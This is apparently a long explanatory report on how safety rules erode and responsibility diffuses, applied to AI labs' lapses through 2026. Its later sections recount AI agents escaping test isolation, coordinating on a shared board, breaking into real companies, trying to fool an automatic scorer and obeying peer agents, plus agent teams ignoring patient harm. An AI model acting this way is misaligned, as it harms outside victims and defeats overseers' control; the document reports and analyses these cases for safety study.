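The main objection to relying on these cases is that most of them are famous because they ended in disaster. Imagine 1,000 companies that operate dangerous equipment, where half the companies let a safety rule slip. Ten of the lax companies and two of the strict ones have a disaster. Investigators would find a neglected rule in ten of the 12 disasters, but they would never visit the 490 lax companies where nothing happened. If ten strict companies had disasters as well, neglect would make no difference to the risk, but investigators would still have ten persuasive case studies of neglect.

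The NTSB report on Bedford cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, which found that crews intentionally broke procedure at least once on 49% of them. At that rate, investigators should expect to find a breach before about half of all accidents even if breaches never contributed to any. The NTSB also cites industry data in which crews who broke procedures were substantially more likely to make errors later in the flight. That suggests breaches matter, though careless crews might be more prone to both.

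Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette, because a player knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's managers thought they understood the problem. Vaughan also warned that, after Columbia, people tended to overlook any mistakes that the reforms following Challenger had prevented.

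The same accident can fit different theories. Barkett and colleagues see normalization in the informal workarounds that operators used before the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The sociologist Charles Perrow had earlier explained the accident as the kind of failure that is inevitable in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another. The two explanations may be compatible, but we can't tell from the accident alone how much each cause contributed.

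More studies do not necessarily solve the problem. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) identified 33 papers on high-risk industries, 14 of them about healthcare. Common themes included production pressure, organizational culture and a lack of bad consequences. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the healthcare papers, but only three discussed people becoming used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on the energy and process industries.

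The review usefully summarizes how researchers explain drift, but it can't show how often drift occurs or causes harm. Most of the papers it reviewed were conceptual or relied on existing accident reports and case studies. One researcher did all the coding, and the resulting model remains untested. The team also searched for papers that used terms such as "normalization of deviance", so it was unlikely to find studies of workplaces where rules had held. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it covered, which is a stronger claim than this kind of search can support.

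Hindsight may affect which old documents investigators quote, but NASA classified foam damage as an accepted risk in 1992, and the Bedford recorder captured the skipped checks before anyone knew the outcome. These records establish that the tolerance existed before the accidents, but not how much it raised the risk.

In a 2013 paper that Sedlar and colleagues discuss, Dillon and colleagues examined the anomalies NASA reported before and after both shuttle disasters. NASA reported fewer anomalies as successful missions accumulated. Dillon and colleagues thought staff had probably stopped regarding some events as anomalies, although successful repairs would also have reduced the number of reports.

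Vaughan's account allows for most drift to end without disaster. People come to believe a breach is safe because they repeat it without harm, so the theory predicts many uneventful breaches for every accident. This makes it hard to refute by pointing to organizations that drifted and survived. It also means that a manager cannot use the theory to judge how dangerous a particular shortcut is.

To estimate that danger, researchers would need to know how often people take the shortcut and how often harm follows, compared with similar occasions when they obey the rule. Business aviation has measured how often crews skip one check. An AI lab could do the same by comparing, for every release, the tests its policy required with the tests its teams ran. Linking skipped tests to harm would be much harder.

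## What happens when everyone shares responsibility for safety?

When several people could report a problem, each is usually less likely to do so. The problem may still get reported, because a larger group has more people who might speak up. In filmed street conflicts, victims were more likely to get help when more people were present. But extra people can slow a response or make each check less careful, and teams of AI agents have recently shown a similar weakness.

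### A seizure over the intercom

Diffusion of responsibility is the weaker sense of duty each person feels when many others could act. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested it on students who sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, the speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students couldn't find out what anyone else was doing about it.

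| Who the student thought could hear the seizure | Students | Reported it before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other person | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, every student who thought they alone could hear another student having a seizure eventually reported it, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Many of the students who did not report it were still worried, with trembling hands, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought other listeners made it easier to hesitate because the group shared the duty to help and any blame for not helping, and because someone else might already have gone for help. The students said the other listeners had not affected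 what they did, so asking lab staff whether they rely on colleagues to raise safety concerns may not reveal much.

But the victim needs only one person to act. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Using the table's figures, the chance of help is about 85% with one bystander, 85% with two and 84% with five, so the extra people almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance.

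After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, but none of those in the largest group had, and they didn't make up for the delay later. A similar delay could matter a great deal before a model release, since an objection raised after the launch can't prevent it.

### Street fights and open secrets

Later experiments mostly confirmed that individuals help less when others are present. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review in which people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. But the effect depends on who the others are. In one experiment, women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more willing to intervene among other women and less willing among men.

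In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of intervention by about 10%. On average, 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened. Most bystanders did not intervene, as Darley and Latané would have expected, but the victim usually got help.

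The researchers counted gestures and calming touches as interventions, which makes the 90.9% intervention rate easier to reach. According to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10 public conflicts*, they warned that some bystanders in these nightlife districts may have been drinking, and that the correlation between crowd size and intervention may not be causal.

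A street fight also differs from a missing safety test in ways that favor intervention. Everyone can see that something is wrong and that nobody has stopped it yet. A researcher who notices a gap in a safety report may not be sure of either, and in that respect is more like a student at the intercom.

Evidence from offices is less reassuring than the street footage. Hussain, Shu and colleagues studied employees at a Fortune 500 company and ran two experiments for *The voice bystander effect* (2019). According to a summary by Maryland Smith Research (2019), each employee was less willing to raise a problem when several colleagues also knew about it. This held after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where colleagues got on well with managers, since any of them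 could then pass the problem on.

In an AI lab, a violation may go unreported because everyone knows about it. If 30 people have noticed that the lab skipped a test before its last release, each can reasonably assume that management has heard.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation as a game in which one volunteer can secure a benefit for everyone in the group, but each member would rather someone else did it.

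Suppose n engineers know that a release is missing a test, and a single objection would get the test run. If anyone objects, every engineer gains b. Anyone who objects also loses c, perhaps in time or a manager's goodwill, where c is smaller than b. An objector ends up with b − c. An engineer who stays silent gets b if a colleague objects, and nothing if nobody does.

An engineer who is sure that a colleague will object does better by staying silent. One who is sure that nobody else will object does better by speaking. In the symmetric equilibrium, all the engineers stay silent with the same probability, q, and none of them could do better by changing strategy. For that to be true, speaking and staying silent must be equally attractive:

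b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

Here q^(n−1) is the chance that all of an engineer's colleagues stay silent. Solving the equation gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n engineers stay silent is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table shows the results when the burden of objecting is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2).

| Engineers who know | Chance that a given engineer objects | Chance that nobody objects |
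|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

In this game, telling more people about the problem makes it less likely that anyone objects. The chance that nobody objects rises toward a limit of c/b, so in a large group, what a person loses by objecting matters more than the exact number of people. With ten engineers, that chance is 46% if c/b is 0.5 and about 4% if it is 0.05.

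The engineers gain nothing on average by waiting for one another to object. Each can expect b − c, the same payoff they could guarantee by always objecting. The public may do much worse, because b includes only what the engineers themselves gain or care about.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that everyone has noticed the problem, knows how many others have, and faces the same b and c. Everyone also decides at the same time, without talking, and only once. In a real team, one engineer can ask whether anyone has raised the problem, and Diekmann found that the game has a definite solution only when the players can communicate freely. Costs also differ between people. *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020) extends the game so that people volunteer if their cost is low enough relative to their benefit, and that cutoff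 falls as the group grows.

The assumption that one objection is enough can also be wrong. Several Thiokol engineers objected to launching Challenger, and NASA launched it anyway. If managers can overrule a lone objector, a second or third objector may help.

Naming an owner changes who people expect to object, without making it easier for anyone to do so. Suppose all ten engineers know that raising missing tests is Maria's job. The others expect her to object, so they stay silent. She knows they will stay silent, so she objects, because she gets b − c if she does and nothing if she doesn't. This is also an equilibrium, and the chance that nobody objects falls from 17% to zero.

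That zero holds only if Maria notices every problem. If she misses one in five and her colleagues have stopped looking, 20% of problems go unreported, which is slightly worse than having no owner. The benefits to her of objecting must also outweigh the harms, and naming her as the owner doesn't guarantee that.

### What volunteers do in experiments

Experiments support the game's prediction about individuals better than its prediction about groups. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew, while the theory predicts they should become more common. Some randomness in people's choices could explain this, because in a large group even a few people who act unpredictably make it likely that someone volunteers. *Yes,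 I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested groups of three to about 100 and found that volunteering neither rose nor fell steadily with group size.

At work, team size may not affect how likely each person is to volunteer. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people online to rate user comments for hate speech. They then asked each team for a volunteer to rate 30 more comments. If at least one person agreed, everyone on the team received a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Around 93% remembered their team's size, so most had not overlooked it.

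When the researchers told other workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the money, team size did matter. This is encouraging for safety work, because many lab staff presumably consider it important. But objecting to a release, unlike rating comments, might offend someone.

Workers in the main experiment were also more likely to volunteer if they thought someone else on their team would. The game predicts the opposite, since a second volunteer achieves nothing. The result fits a descriptive norm much better. If lab staff behave this way, a widely known violation is dangerous more because they keep hearing no objections and conclude that nobody objects than because everyone expects a colleague to do so.

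### When extra checkers make each other careless

Organizations often respond to a failure by adding another check. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarizes Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. Backups can share a weakness, so one fault can defeat them all. People may shirk because they expect others to catch what they miss. And a system that seems safer can encourage people to take more risks.

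Norman's example of shirking was NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspected that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, but we can't tell from the crash alone whether fewer reviewers would have found the fault.

The effect of shirking depends on how strong it is. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) compared Sagan's illustrative model with versions in which shirking is milder. In every version below, one guard alone has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and a group succeeds if at least one of its guards stops the attack.

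| Guards | Each added guard costs everyone 15 percentage points | Each added guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% | Each added guard cuts it by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in every version, but adding a sixth is disastrous in one and harmless in another. Bunn found the version that falls to zero implausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards. He noted that nobody had published data on the size of the effect and suggested measuring it in exercises with mock attackers. An AI lab could run a similar exercise by leaving a required test out of a practice report and counting how many reviewers notice.

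Hospitals have better data, because many require two nurses to check a dose before giving it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. For 92.5% of those, the nurses checked together, but one told the other something that could influence the result. Only 36, or 1%, received two independent checks.

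Required double-checks made no clear difference to the number of errors. The estimated effect was an 11% reduction in the odds of an error, with an uncertainty range from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. When nurses could decide for themselves, they double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps people check more carefully when they choose to, but the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful in general.

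This isn't direct evidence of shirking. A second nurse who hears the first nurse's answer before checking may repeat the mistake even while trying hard, which is closer to Sagan's point about shared weaknesses. Each required check also took an average of 6.4 minutes, so nurses had a practical reason to hurry.

Other evidence on double-checking is somewhat more favorable. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. A later systematic review, described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found too little evidence that two checkers do better than one, partly because most studies had not established whether the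 checks were independent.

### Five signatures on one release

Suppose an AI lab requires five teams to sign off on a release, and each team that reads the safety report has a 50% chance of noticing that a test is missing. If all five read it independently, the chance that they all miss this is about 3%. If only the first team reads it and the other four sign because they trust that team, the chance is 50%, even though the release form still has five signatures.

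Signing in sequence makes the second outcome more likely, because later teams know that earlier ones have approved. A team that notices the gap may assume the others saw it and had a reason to accept it. Objecting also becomes more awkward with each signature, since it means challenging several colleagues and delaying a release that looks nearly finished. The people who wrote the report may also have been less careful because they expected five reviews.

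The approval rule matters too. If a release goes ahead unless someone objects, the reviewers face something like the volunteer's dilemma. If it needs every team's signature, a team can't leave the problem to others by doing nothing, though it can still sign without reading.

Giving each team a different job avoids much of this. A biology team that is the only one checking the biology tests is like the student who thought nobody else could hear. But dividing the work can leave gaps between teams. The biology team may approve its tests because it assumes a filter will block dangerous questions, while the filter team approves the filter because it assumes the model knows little biology. Both could pass review without anyone having checked whether the finished product was safe.

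### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work at AI labs, often in teams, so labs also need to know whether agents leave safety to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, across five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose how far to favor safety over cost. In one version a single agent did the whole job, and in the team version a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

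Software written by teams usually caught fewer cases than software written by a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A lab therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from how one agent behaves alone.

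To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams tested the complete software less often than single agents and were less likely to discover that it would harm patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents passed the problem to another agent, explained it away or ignored it. Across all five models, the average gap between teams and single agents was 24 points. It shrank to about 4 once the researchers accounted for how often agents tested the software, discovered the harm and tried to fix it.

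That strongly supports diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task. However, the model reading the transcripts had access to the number of sepsis cases the software had missed, which may have biased its judgments, even though it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The agents may also have failed to act for a different reason than the students at the intercom. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and each coding agent had instructions to build one part of the software. Staying within that assignment is often right, but in this case it left nobody looking after the software as a whole.

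The researchers tried to close the gap by changing how the teams worked. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, a group chat partly helped some of the more capable models. Telling every coding agent in that task that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap either.

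Naming one coding agent as safety lead worked better, though unevenly across models. The lead had to make sure the finished system met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the manager agent. It brought teams close to the behavior of single agents in nearly every case, but with one model an 8-point gap remained in the news task. The specification seems to have worked mainly by making agents more cautious, since it did not make them test more or find more problems.

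These experiments are closer to the work of an AI lab than the studies of students, nurses and guards, but they tested only Claude models on tasks with deliberately incompatible goals. We can also infer little from them about how human staff would respond to a safety lead. A human lead can get tired, worry about a promotion or lack the authority to change a colleague's work, while the agent in the experiment had explicit permission to change anything.

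## Which safety lapses at AI labs have been visible, and how were they answered?

Since 2024, outsiders have learned of rushed safety tests, missing safety reports and AI models that broke into other companies' computers during testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have each had at least one such lapse. A few look like corner-cutting, but others were mistakes, and in some the company relied on an exception it had made for itself. The companies mostly replied with explanations and new procedures, and rarely said whether they had disciplined anyone.

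### A week to test GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new versions of its technology. The next spring it had to apply a new protocol for catastrophic risks to GPT-4o, which was due out in May. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

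OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4 Omni took just one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. One of three sources said, "We basically failed at the process." A representative of the team responsible for the tests agreed that the time was compressed but said the team had done them. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

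These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because nobody said the team left out a test. If the protocol set no minimum time, the team complied with it even though it finished in a week. But whether the team cut corners depends on whether rushing made the tests worse, which outsiders can't check.

Few employees would have known how the tests went, but everyone invited to the GPT-4o launch party could work out that the leadership had planned it before seeing any results. Staff probably learned more about the company's priorities from that than from the written protocol. The public learned about the rush in July, two months after the launch, and OpenAI published the model's system card in August.

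### Safety reports that came late

In 2023, several AI companies told the White House they would publish reports on significant new models. Google, OpenAI and xAI were among 16 companies that made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2025, all three released models without such a report.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25 |
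| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20 |

Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety, that the model was still experimental, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. When the card appeared, outside experts complained that it contained little detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

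OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would get no separate system card because it was not a "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable. A month later the company published some safety results for the model on a web page.

Each company claimed an exception that depended on a definition it had written itself. Google's was harder to defend because the public was already using the model. OpenAI's was more reasonable in terms of risk because the company had already tested models more capable than GPT-4.1. Without a report, nobody outside a company can tell whether it skipped any tests.

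### Rivals criticize xAI

xAI released Grok 4 a day after its chatbot praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, and published no account of the model's safety testing. The following week, researchers at two competitors objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation "reckless", but conceded that the release practices of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had problems too.

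Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, the lapse was a failure to publish the results, which xAI did not release until its model card came out six weeks after the launch. It published its finished safety framework at the same time, about three months after the deadline it had set itself.

The criticism of xAI showed that somebody disapproved, as the swept piles of litter did in the parking garage experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, but much more explicitly. Staff at every lab could read that respected researchers considered a missing safety report unacceptable, just after three companies had made late reports look normal.

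However, the critics worked for xAI's competitors, one of them for OpenAI, which had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier. Employees at xAI could easily have dismissed the complaints as rivalry. xAI published the card after the criticism, but it may have planned to do so anyway.

### Anthropic reviews its own compliance

Anthropic reported its own lapses in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and the policy had been unclear about where to record changes to the tests. Some tests also omitted standard techniques that might have raised the model's scores, such as having it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

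The three-day delay seems minor. The weak testing technique could have mattered more, because it can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic did not describe any of these lapses as deliberate, so they were probably errors.

Until Anthropic published its review, only its own staff could have known about most of these lapses. Disclosing them counts in the company's favor, but it also chose which lapses to include and judged how serious each one was. The outside reader who later compared Anthropic's policy with its publications on Mythos found a probable breach that the company had not announced.

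### A disputed breach of California's law

In February 2026, weeks after Senate Bill 53 took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by not following its own safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards in case such a model acted deceptively or against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

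OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It considered those safeguards necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, which its tests and internal experts suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it would clarify the wording.

The Midas Project didn't need a leak for this, because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's system card. But the two sides disagreed about what the rule meant, so the case does not establish either corner-cutting or an innocent mistake. It also shows a weakness in the law, since a company that writes a vague framework has more room to argue that it complied.

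### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills escaped from their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they used a shared file service as a message board, got online and looked for ways to cheat on their test.

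People at OpenAI had several chances to notice that the isolation was failing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a June alert documented in the company's technical report. The earliest warning in the table below comes from *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), by New York Times reporters who had seen the emails.

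| When | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates, and the employees said no extra protections followed |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents online without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
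| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| July 4 and 5 | Heavy use by the agents knocked out the file service | Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, and testing resumed |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the breach the next day |

The executives' reply is the closest thing to corner-cutting in this case. The two employees spoke anonymously, but if their account is right, managers knew about a specific weakness and left it alone to save time. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, so the executives may have thought it was strong enough. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

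The handling of the May and June warnings looks more like an error of judgment or communication. One team had seen the message board, but the people who repaired the file service in July apparently thought they were fixing an ordinary security fault. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this well, since nobody needed to hide anything.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on July 21, that it had also "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards it uses on released models, because it wanted to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. This is a legitimate reason to remove filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

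But it's a poor reason for not watching what the model does. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. The company later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitors that only send alerts should not lower a model's score, so running them would probably have taken money and effort without making the results less accurate.

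### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the attack before it knew who was behind it. It published a security notice on July 16 and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21.

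OpenAI's initial explanation, that the agents had broken in to obtain the test's answers, was incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

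Some agents refused, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical." Another agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whose instructions they followed. Conditions were unusually favorable for rule-breaking to spread, because an agent joining the board could see both the breach and its peers' approval of it.

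OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts and let them talk to its staff, but asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which excluded the ignored signs in May and June. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents behaved in the worst week, but has to rely mostly on OpenAI and on leaks for what its staff did beforehand. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May.

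OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It came closer to admitting fault in a shorter post published the same day, which said they "should have". OpenAI also required monitoring for tests of its most capable models that use tools, and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

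These changes delayed OpenAI's work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had paused some of its training and that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. OpenAI's August post does not mention disciplining anyone.

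In September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again.

### One contractor and three companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. The review began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement. Anthropic stopped all its cyberattack tests that day and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. It notified the victims on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

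Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that had built the tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open, and neither company knew. Two of the victims had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

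This was an error, because nobody knowingly left the connection open. But Anthropic acknowledged it could have checked every route to the internet before testing and watched the logs as the tests ran. It described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", in which investigators look for causes rather than someone to blame so that people will speak freely. Anthropic said it would make its fixes as though it alone were responsible.

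Like OpenAI, Anthropic had to correct its first account. In September, it reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed and that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It wrote that it should not have been so confident about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. The open connection was still a human error, but it did not fully explain what the models did afterward.

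Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate, with a possible extension, and allowed it to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also let employees share confidential information with METR. These terms were broader than OpenAI's. Some members of Congress still criticized Anthropic, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, for withholding information they had requested and for taking months to detect the first incident it had disclosed.

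The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a similar case at Meta, in which Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta said that Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was working on new standards for such tests.

Google confirmed a security lapse of its own in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, wrote that Google's Gemini models had broken into three companies in May during tests by Irregular, reportedly without taking any information. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had until then been one of the few leading labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three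 companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google of keeping the incidents quiet for months.

*Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (i24NEWS, 2026) quotes Google's Heather Adkins as saying the incidents showed how important it was to train powerful models to behave responsibly. She is right, but better behavior by the model would not have closed the internet connection.

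Anthropic, Google and Meta had very similar lapses within a few months of each other. They shared a contractor, Irregular, which is a simpler explanation than carelessness spreading from lab to lab. Outsiders who did not know about Irregular might have suspected that kind of spread.

An apparent escape can also happen without anyone breaking the isolation rule. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

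### Safeguards left off inside the labs

Two researchers at GovAI argued that missing safeguards were a broader problem. At a September 29 briefing, which Fortune reported in October, Alan Chan said that labs often had not deployed safeguards on their internal models or tested those models thoroughly. He thought this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not say which ones (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also suspected that labs' published tests don't reflect how the labs use their models.

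The companies' own findings support his view that safeguards are important. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

It is less clear that anyone broke a rule by leaving the safeguards off. Both companies openly said they had removed safeguards to measure what their models could do. OpenAI required monitoring for tests like these only after the breach, so staff who ran the July tests without it may have followed every rule that applied to them. If Chan is right about how common this is, running internal models without safeguards had become the descriptive norm in the labs. The employees who emailed OpenAI's executives would then have been objecting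 to a normal practice, which is harder than reporting a violation.

### How the public found out

| Case | Who could see it first | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed tests of GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI staff, then the press | Said the tests were complete, though compressed |
| Anthropic's policy lapses, 2024 | Anthropic staff | Published them and judged the risk minimal |
| Missing reports at OpenAI and Google, 2025 | Anyone | Said the models were not frontier models or were still experimental |
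| Missing report on Grok 4, 2025 | Anyone | Adviser said xAI had run tests, and a report followed |
| Alleged breach of Senate Bill 53, 2026 | Readers of OpenAI's documents | Denied it |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Some OpenAI staff, then Hugging Face | Published reports, paused some training and required more monitoring |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Nobody, until Anthropic searched its records | Stopped the tests, disclosed the incidents and invited METR to investigate |
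| Break-in during Meta's tests, 2026 | Meta, which disclosed it | Attributed it to the contractor's mistake |
| Break-ins during Google's tests, 2026 | The public learned from the press | Confirmed the report |

This list is a poor basis for ranking the labs, because a lab that searches harder will find more lapses, and one that publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. If it had checked a random 1% of those runs, it would have had only about a 6% chance of finding any of the six.

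Companies that report their own lapses also decide how to describe them, and their first descriptions can be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their explanations within two months. They might not have done so without a longer investigation, which smaller lapses rarely get.

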